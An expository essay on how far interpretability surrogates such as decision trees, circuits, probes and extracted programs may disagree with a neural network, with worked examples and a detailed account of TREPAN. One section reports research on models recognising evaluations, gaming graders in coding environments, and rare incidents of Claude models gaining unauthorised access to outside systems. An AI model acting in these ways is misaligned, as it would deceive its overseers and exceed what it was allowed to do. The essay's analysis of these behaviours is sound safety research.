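# How far may an explanation of a neural network disagree with the network?

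## What it means for an explanation to disagree with a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on examples. An input, such as an image or a sentence, passes through layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the previous list, and the last layer gives the output. The numbers in between are called activations. Anyone with access to the network can print every activation, but nobody can predict what a modern language model will do on a new input by looking at its billions of weights. Interpretability research tries to make networks easier to understand, often by building something simpler that behaves as the network does and studying that instead.

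The simpler thing, called a surrogate, takes several forms. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. A program carries out the network's task in readable steps instead of matrix arithmetic. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that predicts some property, such as whether a sentence is favourable or hostile. A circuit is a subset of the network's own components, and researchers test it by ablating the other components, which means replacing their activations with zero, an average or a value from another input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, uses f for the model to be explained and g for the surrogate. Almost every g differs from its f somewhere.

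### Fidelity and the disagreement rate

How often f and g differ depends on which inputs count, and how heavily. The input distribution, P, is the rule that settles this. The fidelity of g to f is the probability that they give the same output on an input x from P, and the disagreement rate is what remains:

fidelity(g, f; P) = Pr[ g(x) = f(x) ]

disagreement(g, f; P) = Pr[ g(x) ≠ f(x) ] = 1 − fidelity(g, f; P)

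*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) calls this quantity probabilistic fidelity. It also defines a version for a finite list of examples, which is the fraction of them on which the surrogate and the network agree. People usually want to know the probabilistic fidelity, but they can measure only the finite version.

Suppose a chatbot f either answers or refuses each request, and someone explains it with the rule g, "refuse if the request names a weapon". The chatbot receives five kinds of request. P describes the requests from ordinary users, and Q describes those from people seeking harmful help.

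| Request | Network f | Surrogate g | Right output | Share under P | Share under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | answer | answer | answer | 70% | 10% |
| How to build a bomb | refuse | refuse | refuse | 15% | 30% |
| The history of the longbow | answer | refuse | answer | 8% | 10% |
| A weapon recipe, asked for in code | answer | answer | refuse | 5% | 30% |
| How to poison a neighbour | refuse | answer | refuse | 2% | 20% |

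The rule and the network disagree on the longbow and the poison. Under P, those two rows make up 8% and 2% of the traffic, so the disagreement rate is 10% and the fidelity is 90%. Under Q, they make up 30% combined, so fidelity drops to 70% even though f and g haven't changed.

In the fourth row, the network and the rule agree, but both are wrong. Their agreement counts toward fidelity, which compares g with f, but not toward accuracy, which compares either of them with the right output. Under P, the network is 95% accurate and the rule is 85% accurate. A rule that caught the coded request would be a better filter but a worse explanation of this network. Ozaki and colleagues therefore treat fidelity as the relevant measure when the aim is to approximate a model rather than the truth.

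Testing for equality suits a network with a handful of possible outputs. A language model gives a probability for every word or word fragment (token) that might come next, and no surrogate will reproduce all of those exactly. One can instead compare only the top choices, or compare the whole distributions, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports both measures for circuits obtained by further training a model. Across 96 runs, the circuit picked the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples, with a median KL divergence of 0.215. The first figure does not measure changes in confidence that leave the answer the same.

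Papers also differ in what they count as one agreement. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They count a sequence as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that the training covered. A 90% score on that test is harder to reach than 90% on a single choice between two candidates.

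### Three meanings of "faithful"

Huang and colleagues call a program "causally faithful" once its fidelity, the share of inputs on which its output matches the network's, reaches 90%.

A stricter usage requires the outputs to keep agreeing after someone changes an activation inside the network. The usual test is the interchange intervention, which requires an explanation with an intermediate step matched to a specific place in the network. The tester runs the network on one input and records the activations at that place, then runs it on a second input with the recorded activations substituted there. The tester makes the corresponding swap in the explanation and compares its output with the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the two outputs agree.

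The third usage concerns whether the explanation describes how the network arrives at its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness this way and separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this "mechanistic faithfulness". The word "faithfulness" suits this sense best, since "fidelity" already covers agreement of outputs.

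Two models can make the same predictions using different reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the work on evaluating explanations relies on the assumption, which they state but do not endorse, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Suppose the task is to check whether a list of n numbers, each between 1 and n, contains every number exactly once. The answer is yes for [3, 1, 2] and no for [1, 2, 2]. One procedure sorts the list and compares the result with 1, 2, …, n. Another looks for duplicates, because n numbers from a range of n with no duplicate must include them all. The two procedures agree on every list, so each has 100% fidelity to the other under any input distribution, but only the first produces a sorted list along the way.

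In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built six such procedures into transformers by hand, four that sort and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. They scored how similar the internal representations were. The average was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorters and counters, so the internal representations carry information about the procedure that the outputs do not. What counts as the same mechanism still depends on how coarse a description one wants. Sorting upwards and sorting downwards could be one algorithm or two, and Sun and Toneva argue that no notion of equivalence works until someone fixes the level of description.

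A difference in mechanism matters because people check only a sample of inputs, and two mechanisms that agree on the sample may disagree on other inputs. Olah gives a toy example in which the network computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. The surrogate is a transcoder, a replacement for a layer that learns to predict the layer's output while keeping few of its own units active. When Olah made one particular input recur in 5% of the training data, the transcoder memorised it, developing a unit devoted to that input. The network has no such unit and treats that input like any other. Olah presents the note as preliminary, and an extra penalty during training largely removed the extra unit in this toy model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in another toy model, where the surrogate replaces a chain of several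 steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still matches the network's behaviour.

This is a problem for safety work because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, finding no mechanism for deception in a surrogate does not show that the network lacks one.

Full-sized language models show a similar gap when one stands in for another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) compares eleven of them on yes-or-no questions about short passages. It measures how strongly each model favours yes over no, and how far that preference moves when each sentence is deleted in turn. The median r² between pairs of models was 0.718 for the preferences but only 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. Some of the higher figure comes from the models sharing right answers. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the r² for preferences was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 when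 questions with different correct answers were analysed separately.

### An explanation as three choices

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts these tests into one scheme. (The title recalls a brain-scanning study whose standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) On its account an explanation is a surrogate, and three choices define the task of finding one:

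- μ, a distribution over the questions about the network that the explanation should answer;
- ℰ, the set of admissible explanations;
- D, a measure of the error between the network's answer to a question and the explanation's answer.

The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the questions:

L(e) = average of D( network's answer to q, e's answer to q ), for q drawn from μ

If the questions are "what does f output on x?" with x drawn from P, and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, then L is the disagreement rate. If the questions are interchange interventions instead, L is one minus the interchange intervention accuracy. Two of the three meanings of "faithful" therefore use the same formula with different questions. Mechanism is harder to reduce to a choice of μ. An explanation can be said to have found *the* mechanism only if, on the chosen questions, it is the only member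 of ℰ that reaches the lowest risk.

Comparing outputs often doesn't show which circuit explains a network correctly. The paper gives the example of a network with one input bit X and two internal nodes, A and B, which both copy X. The network outputs "A or B", which always equals X. A circuit that keeps only A and sets B to zero also outputs X, as do the circuit that keeps only B and the circuit that keeps both, so all three have zero error on questions about outputs. But if A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input, while the circuit without A still outputs X and is wrong whenever X is 0. Forcing B to 1 reveals the same error in the circuit without B. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in both tests, so a preference for the smallest circuit would have selected one that fails.

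Further questions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but may not shrink it to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or (output 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1) and enumerated its possible explanations. They found 85 circuits with no error and, for each circuit, an average of about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They also tested two different algorithms using interchange interventions, and both scored perfectly. These are toy networks, and the number of explanations fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once. Still, in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

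The four kinds of surrogate fit the scheme as follows, with the usual measure of size in the last column.

| Surrogate | Question (μ) | Admissible explanations (ℰ) | Error (D) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Which class does f give x? | Trees up to some size | Different class | Leaves, internal nodes or depth |
| Program | What does f predict along a sequence? | Programs in one fixed language | Any mismatch in the sequence | Lines |
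| Linear probe | Which property goes with these activations? | Linear functions of the activations | Wrong label | Dimensions or non-zero weights |
| Circuit | What does f output with the rest ablated? | Subgraphs of the network | Different output, or KL divergence | Edges or components |

Unlike the other explanations, a probe is scored against labels for a property, and the score need not depend on f's output. A probe's 95% accuracy therefore does not mean that it is 95% faithful to anything the network does.

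The scheme allows a researcher to choose μ, ℰ and D so that a favoured explanation comes out best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks only that researchers declare their choice, so that readers can treat a short list of candidate explanations as an assumption.

### Counting simplicity

Without a limit on size, finding a surrogate that agrees with the network is trivial, since the network is a perfect surrogate for itself. LIME explicitly trades agreement for simplicity by picking the surrogate g that minimises the sum of its mismatch with the network f near one input and a penalty Ω(g) for complexity. Ω(g) may be the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.

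Ayonrinde and Jaburi (*Evaluating Explanations*, 2025) distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities it posits, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. These measures may rank the same explanations differently. Counting leaves, lines or edges is a way of counting entities, and they warn that such counts give a very complicated object the same weight as a very simple one.

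A program's line count can understate its complexity. Huang and colleagues translated into code two transformers that find the most frequent character in a string. The literal translations ran to 56 lines and 16,201,616 lines, and pruning cut both to three. The short program is a real simplification, because it counts the characters and outputs the most common one. But one line in their language may contain an entire matrix. A line that relates every position to every other, in sequences of up to 150 tokens, can hold 22,500 numbers, and another line may hold a small neural network. Huang and colleagues replace such contents with named operations like "select the matching token" wherever this preserves the program's behaviour. Their program for sorting integers keeps contents that no named operation could replace, and its line count doesn't reflect how much they contain.

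Counting edges has the same problem. In the exclusive-or network, an edge carries a single number from one neuron to another. In a circuit drawn between the attention heads of a language model (the components that move information between positions in a text), an edge carries a whole vector, and each head keeps all its trained weights. Ten such edges can involve more numbers than a tree with a thousand leaves. A probe's count of dimensions is at least a count of numbers, but it leaves out the computation that produced the activations the probe reads.

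Description length in bits depends on what the reader already knows, so it isn't a common measure for all explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it relative to a background theory, and an operation that a specialist can name in two words may take a page to describe to a newcomer. Size counts work best for comparing surrogates of the same kind. Huang and colleagues vary the pressure to prune and plot match accuracy against number of lines, which shows how much accuracy each extra line adds. There is no such curve for comparing trees with circuits, so if a 40-leaf tree and a 40-edge circuit each have 95% fidelity on the same inputs, we can't tell from the counts whether either is simpler.

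## Stating what the explanation is meant to support

Whether 95% fidelity is enough depends on what someone wants to conclude from the explanation. On one view, only 100% is enough, at least when a model's decisions affect people's health or freedom.

### The argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. A separate, simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. Rudin adds that a surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong 10% of the time, and that a user who can't tell when it is wrong can trust neither the surrogate nor the model. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin advises deploying an interpretable model instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the same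 advice, on the ground that even one false positive or false negative could be too many in such decisions.

This argument has a gap in its use of the word "equal", because a surrogate can equal a network in its outputs and still be far smaller. Suppose a network with thousands of weights has learned to tell whether a binary number is even. The rule "check whether the last digit is 0" gives the same answer on every input and fits on one line. Rudin allows for this in a parenthesis, saying that if a perfect explanation exists, the original model was interpretable all along. So the argument shows only that if a network has no short equivalent, every short explanation of it is wrong somewhere, and it must still be shown that a particular network has no short equivalent.

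A counting argument shows that this is likely for a function picked at random. A yes-or-no function of ten binary digits assigns an answer to each of 1,024 inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one function in 2²⁴ (about 17 million) can have a description that short. Jacovi and Goldberg also appeal to the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more things than slots, at least two things must share a slot. They reason that an interpretation approximates the network's reasoning, so it loses information and must deviate on some inputs.

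But training doesn't pick functions at random, and the lost information may not matter. Reordering the ten neurons of a hidden layer, together with their connections, gives up to 3,628,800 arrangements of the weights with identical outputs. A description that leaves out the order loses information without getting anything wrong. Rudin's conclusion probably does hold for large language models, because they have learned more facts than a short program can hold, but it doesn't follow from what an explanation is.

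The inference from 10% disagreement to no trust at all is weaker. The rule from the chatbot example, "refuse if the request names a weapon", has 90% fidelity on ordinary traffic. Someone can still rely on it for recipes if they know that it fails on weapons history and on harmful requests that don't name a weapon, but not if they know only the 90% figure.

### When a false explanation still explains

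Philosophers of science have a different reply to Rudin, which is that good explanations are often false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R a constant. It treats the molecules as if they did not interact, although they do. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, explains why physicists accept this. A more accurate equation, the virial equation, adds correction terms for the interactions:

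PV = nRT · (1 + B·(n/V) + C·(n/V)² + …)

B and C depend on the temperature and on how the molecules interact. In a thin gas n/V is small, so the corrections are close to zero and the equation is nearly the ideal law. Leaving out these corrections makes almost no difference to the result, and it makes the important factors easier to see. At high pressure the corrections matter, so physicists use other laws.

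Sullivan contrasts this with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, but it let nitrogen from farms spread much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped the simplification. Both models contain falsehoods, but the Dutch one distorted something that affected the answer people were using it to find.

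This is Sullivan's test for separating an idealization, meaning a deliberate and useful distortion, from a deceptive explanation. It adapts an account by the philosopher Michael Strevens, on which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. Sullivan offers three rules for checking this in explanations of machine-learning models:

- **map**: g(x) = f(x) for every input x;
- **elimination**: f(x without Y) = f(x), for every subset Y of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant;
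- **prob**: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

The map rule requires 100% fidelity, and combining it with prob requires fidelity above t. Neither checks whether the surrogate has identified the features the network relies on; elimination is meant to check that. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method approached only 85% agreement with the model, and doubts that even 80% is enough for a causal explanation. The standard also depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer looking for bugs may be content with the most probable reason for a decision, but someone the model has turned down for a loan may want the actual reason.

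An explanation written for one purpose can also deceive readers who take it to serve another. Suppose a model refused someone a loan, and the applicant's gender was the largest factor. Advice on how to get the loan next time can reasonably leave gender out, since the applicant can't act on it. But the same advice hides discrimination if it is offered as an account of why the model refused.

The comparison with physics is too favourable to surrogates in one respect. Physicists have a better theory than the gas law, so they can calculate where the law will fail and by how much. A surrogate rarely comes with a series of corrections, so its users have to find its limits by testing. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) partly accepts this, arguing that imperfect explanations keep their scientific value when they are properly bounded and validated. It also replies to Rudin that interpretable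 models are simplifications too. That is true, but they simplify the world rather than another model. When a court uses an interpretable model, that model produces the scores, so the explanation cannot differ from what it explains.

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, goes further and drops the requirement that an explanation be true, provided that it helps its users understand the model. A subway map distorts distances but gets the lines, stations and intersections right, which is what passengers need. Páez borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. An explanatory model may be true enough because it is approximately true, or because it is wrong only in irrelevant respects or in cases nobody cares about. Páez still wants a surrogate to be as faithful as possible, with its limits stated, but balances fidelity against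 what the intended user can understand. The exception for "cases nobody cares about" needs care in safety work, because a rare case may be the one that the explanation has to get right.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want to grade faithfulness instead of asking whether an explanation is faithful or not. Researchers keep refuting explanation methods with single counterexamples, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because every method will have some. They propose grading by model and task, so that a method might pass for the sentiment of film reviews and fail for question answering, and by region of the input space. In the chatbot example, the rule has 100% fidelity on recipes and bombs and 0% on longbows and poison, which is much more useful to know than the overall 90%. They leave the exact measure open. Deciding whether a grade is high enough also requires knowing what the explanation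 is for.

### Five claims and what would refute them

An explanation of the chatbot could support at least five kinds of claim:

- **A hypothesis**: the chatbot may refuse requests because they name weapons.
- **Average behaviour**: it refuses about 23% of ordinary requests.
- **A rare failure rate**: it gives a harmful answer to at most one request in a million.
- **Every input in a domain**: it never gives a harmful answer to a request of under 20 words.
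- **Non-use of a feature**: its decision to refuse does not depend on the user's name.

Disagreements matter least when the explanation is meant to support a hypothesis, such as that weapon names make the chatbot refuse. The chatbot also refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour, although that request names no weapon, so it must be responding to something else as well. This doesn't refute the hypothesis. Refuting it would require showing that weapon names have no effect, for instance by swapping them for harmless words and finding that the refusals stay the same. A surrogate with modest fidelity can therefore be good enough for deciding what to test next.

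However, the hypothesis must be about the network. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who train a network to predict something in nature and then explain the network to learn about nature. Suppose a network predicts a disease from brain scans, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on one region. That region may still play no part in the disease. Even perfect scores on accuracy and faithfulness tests would not show that it does, because neither kind of test examines how the disease works. Oh and Jin conclude that such an explanation can suggest what might be happening, but only if there is also relevant evidence from theory, comparable systems or experiments.

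For a claim about average behaviour, only the rate of disagreement matters. The network's refusal rate and the surrogate's can't differ by more than the disagreement rate:

| Pr[f refuses] − Pr[g refuses] | ≤ Pr[f ≠ g]

On ordinary traffic, the rule refuses 23% of requests. The chatbot disagrees with the rule on 10% of requests, so it must refuse between 13% and 33%. It refuses 17%, because the requests that only the chatbot refuses partly offset those that only the rule refuses. No single disagreement could refute the claim that the chatbot's refusal rate lies in that range, but a change of traffic could. Among people seeking harmful help, the rule refuses 40% of requests and the chatbot refuses 50%, which is above the range.

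Rare failures are much harder. Call an answer harmful if the chatbot should have refused, and call an input a missed hazard if the network's output is harmful and the surrogate predicts a safe one. Then:

Pr[f harmful] ≤ Pr[g harmful] + Pr[missed hazard]

Every missed hazard is a disagreement, so someone who knows only the disagreement rate has to assume that every disagreement might be a missed hazard. If a surrogate with 99.9% fidelity predicts no harmful outputs, we can conclude only that at most one in a thousand of the network's outputs is harmful. That limit is a thousand times too high to support the claim about one in a million.

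Real failures can be about this rare. Anthropic reports searching roughly 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and finding three, or one per 47,000 transcripts. (It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed.) A surrogate with 99.9% fidelity would disagree with the model on about 141 of those transcripts, which could include all three incidents.

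Only missed hazards count against a claim of this kind, and neither disagreement in the chatbot example is a missed hazard. The chatbot is right to answer the longbow question. The rule's prediction of a harmful answer to the poison request is a false alarm, because the chatbot does not give one. So the rule overstates the danger, predicting harmful answers to 7% of ordinary requests when the true figure is 5%.

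One disagreement anywhere in a domain refutes the claim that the surrogate matches the network on every input there, and it invalidates any proof that relied on an exact match. The safety claim may still be true, because only a harmful answer from the chatbot itself would refute it. For example, a ten-word question about longbows might expose a disagreement even though the chatbot's answer is harmless. Whoever made the argument can repair it by excluding such questions from the domain, or by proving that the surrogate's error is always too small to matter.

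Fidelity is very weak evidence of whether a network uses a feature. COMPAS is a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate that depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. A surrogate could therefore use race to reproduce the predictions of a model that never sees it.

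The same correlation undermines the opposite inference, which a safety argument would need. A surrogate built on age and criminal history could closely match a network that does use race. Such a mismatch can also be deliberate. Sullivan cites work by Slack and colleagues in which LIME and SHAP, another method for scoring the importance of features, failed to reveal the feature that mattered most. To refute a claim that the network does not use a feature, one needs two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs from the network. Failing to find such a pair is weaker evidence of non-use if the network has a backup. In the small "A or B" network, removing B changes no output as long as A is present.

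### What developers have claimed

Anthropic's safety documents from 2025 and 2026 use interpretability to support several of these claims. Some are system cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) addresses the worry that a model might behave well only because it recognises a test. The researchers probed the model for internal representations of being evaluated, inhibited those representations, and measured the effects in longer audits and in "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this experiment as its motivating example. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes the same approach in a later model.

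The claim is that the model's good behaviour does not depend on its recognising the test. If behaviour gets worse when the researchers suppress the representations, that is evidence against the claim. If behaviour stays the same, that supports the claim, but only to the extent that the researchers suppressed every representation the model could use to recognise the test. A backup copy would spoil the experiment, as A does in the small network.

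In 2026, Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview's activations across many transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. It also looked for the internal representations behind destructive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary, describes the main tool as a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label. The labels include "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Until an intervention tests them, these labels are hypotheses about what the features represent, and any claim that a feature contributed to a destructive action is also a hypothesis.

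Monitoring at this scale can also support claims about averages. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded in coding environments where models had good opportunities to game the grader. A few misread episodes would hardly change that number, but a consistent bias in the readings would. The same readings would be poor evidence that some much rarer thought never occurs.

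Other tools turn activations directly into sentences. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, warns that one such method, the NLA, produces made-up specific details, though its recurring themes are more trustworthy. The digest recommends using it to generate hypotheses that auditors then check by other means.

The main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) are of another kind, because they concern rare or unseen failures. None is a claim that the models will behave safely on every input. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers, where misalignment means goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend. Another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report gives four arguments for the claim about unknown misalignment, only one of which is the alignment assessment of the models themselves.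 The others concern experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and the training of the models in question. One limitation listed in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, but now puts more effort into catching misbehaviour as it happens and tracing its causes afterwards. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the written reasoning of newer models may reveal less. Tracing the cause of an incident takes a good hypothesis and a way to test it, but a monitor has to meet a harder standard because each hazard it misses is a failure.

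None of this is a claim with a defined threshold for passing. In its 2025 pilot, on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it chose the title "risk report" over "safety case" because it was not arguing that it had reached a specific, predetermined level of risk. That is candid, but it makes the claims hard to refute. If "very unlikely" has no number attached, nobody can say how many missed hazards would prove it wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies in general do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. A claim that others could check would state the harm, the inputs it covers and the highest rate it allows.

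## Fitting a decision tree to a network

A small decision tree is one of the easiest surrogates to read. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests that lead to a leaf, which holds the answer. Standard algorithms build trees from examples with correct labels. To explain a network, one replaces those labels with the network's own outputs, including its mistakes. In the chatbot example, the tree's training data must therefore label the coded weapon recipe "answer".

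Training the tree on the network's outputs instead of correct labels also ends the shortage of data. People usually have to supply correct labels, but the network can produce an output for any input, real or invented.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built an algorithm called TREPAN on this idea. It runs the network on the training examples and records the outputs as labels. The tree begins as a single leaf, and TREPAN replaces leaves with tests one at a time, always choosing the leaf n with the highest value of

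reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the tree's estimated fidelity on those inputs. The score, reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), is the leaf's contribution to the overall disagreement rate. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 95% of them scores 0.02, so TREPAN expands it before a leaf that receives 5% and matches on 70%, which scores 0.015. A leaf that receives one input in a million scores at most 0.000001. TREPAN will almost never expand it, even if the tree disagrees with the network on all of those inputs, so this order suits claims about average behaviour but not about rare failures.

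An ordinary algorithm chooses each test using the training examples that reach the leaf, and their number falls quickly as the tree grows. One of the data sets covers 303 heart patients, so after four even splits only about 19 are left in each branch. TREPAN therefore generates more inputs. It draws a random value for each feature according to how often the values occur in the training data, ensures that the resulting input satisfies all the tests above the leaf, and runs the network on it. In the 1995 experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test.

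The best test is the one that best separates the network's different outputs, usually measured by information gain. Suppose the network outputs "yes" for 50 examples and "no" for 50. The entropy of these outputs, a measure of how mixed they are, is 1 bit. A test that sends 40 yeses and 10 noes one way, and the rest the other way, leaves 0.72 bits on each side, for a gain of 0.28. The 1995 version uses a normalised form of information gain. TREPAN starts from the best test of a single feature and tries to extend it to an m-of-n test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n conditions. For example, from "2 of {a, b}" it tries "2 of {a, b, c}" and "3 of {a, b, c}".

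TREPAN uses two rules to stop growing the tree. The first makes a leaf final once there is high confidence that nearly all the inputs reaching it get the same output from the network. In 1995 the requirement was 95% confidence that at least 95% of them do. By a formula in Craven's *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), meeting it takes 52 outputs if all are identical. The second rule limits the number of tests in the tree, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15.

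TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any classifier, but its tests need not correspond to anything inside the network.

### Ten tests and nine answers in ten

Craven and Shavlik tried the algorithm on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where copying of a gene starts), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The figures are averages over several splits of the data.

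| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Tests in the tree | Conditions in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 |

A tree can be almost as accurate as a network and still often disagree with it. On the promoter task, the tree is only 3 points less accurate than the network, but they disagree on 14.3% of examples. Because there are two possible outputs, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. The network alone is therefore right on about 8.7% of all examples, and the tree alone on about 5.7%. Fidelity can also be lower for one group of people than for another without this showing in the average, and small test sets make the estimate of fidelity uncertain,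 which is why Ozaki and colleagues extract trees with a statistical guarantee.

Craven's thesis allowed each tree up to 31 tests and reached fidelities of 89.1% to 96.8% on six tasks. The promoter trees had 89.1% fidelity and averaged 11.7 tests. Those tests contained 105.5 conditions, over four times as many as before, and counting only the tests would miss most of that increase.

The thesis also removed parts of TREPAN to measure their effect. When TREPAN drew its invented inputs uniformly, ignoring which values were common in the data, fidelity fell considerably on three of the six tasks, because the algorithm used its tests on regions where real inputs seldom occur. When it invented no inputs, fidelity on the heart and promoter tasks often fell as the tree grew. Fidelity therefore depends on the inputs used to fit the tree as well as those used to test it.

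Craven also fitted a tree to a network that controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding whether a car should stop or continue. The tree had four tests and was fitted only on downward traffic. It matched 89.4% of the network's decisions in that traffic and about 91% after Craven added upward traffic, so this distribution shift did not reduce agreement. The disagreements clustered where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally, and the tree nearly always agreed when one action was rated clearly higher. VIPER, a later method, extracts trees from such controllers to run in the network's place.

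The other network predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with a single test reached about 80% fidelity on whether the rate would rise or fall, and as many as 30 more tests barely improved it. Craven attributes this to most of the network's predictions being close to zero and switching between "up" and "down" too often for a tree to match. Yet trading on the extracted tree, which had five tests, earned nearly the same profit over the 216 test days as trading on the network, because the tree captured the large predicted moves. The tree could therefore support a claim about profit, but not one about what the network predicts on a particular day.

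A disagreement between the tree and the network can matter even when the network's decision is a close call. If a chatbot only just decides to answer a harmful request and the tree predicts a refusal, someone relying on the tree would miss the hazard. For elevators, it is reasonable to treat disagreements on close calls as harmless if the network's ratings are roughly right.

### The price of a diagonal line

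Some of a tree's disagreements with the network come from the form of its tests, and no amount of data removes them. Suppose a network takes two numbers, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and outputs "yes" when x1 + x2 is greater than 1. On a square with x1 along the bottom and x2 up the side, the boundary between yes and no runs diagonally from the top left corner to the bottom right. A tree that compares one feature at a time with a threshold can divide the square only along vertical and horizontal lines, so its boundary can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

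Let the tree cut x1 into k equal strips and give each strip its best threshold on x2. Within a strip the diagonal drops by 1/k, and the best threshold is halfway down. The tree is then wrong in two triangles, each with two sides of length 1/(2k) and so an area of 1/(8k²). Over all the strips this comes to

k × 2 × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

If every point in the square is equally likely, this area is the disagreement rate. Each strip uses two leaves.

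| Strips (k) | Leaves | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 6.25% |
| 25 | 50 | 1% |
| 250 | 500 | 0.1% |

No other tree with tests of this kind and the same number of leaves does better. If the diagonal crosses a leaf over a width s, the leaf's rectangle contains an s-by-s square with the diagonal running from corner to corner. Whichever answer the leaf gives, it is wrong on half of that square, an area of s²/2. The widths add up to 1, so with L leaves the total error is smallest when every width is 1/L, which gives 1/(2L). The strips achieve this, since L = 2k.

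Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that algorithms that find provably optimal trees could use a network's outputs as their labels. This would remove the errors TREPAN makes by choosing one test at a time, but not errors due to the kind of test the tree uses.

A linear surrogate, "yes if x1 + x2 > 1", never disagrees with the network. A tree does better on a different network, one that outputs "yes" when exactly one of the two numbers is above a half. A tree with four leaves matches that network, which no linear rule can do. How complex a surrogate must be to match a network therefore depends on the kind of rule it uses, and a low fidelity score may mean only that this kind of rule doesn't suit the network.

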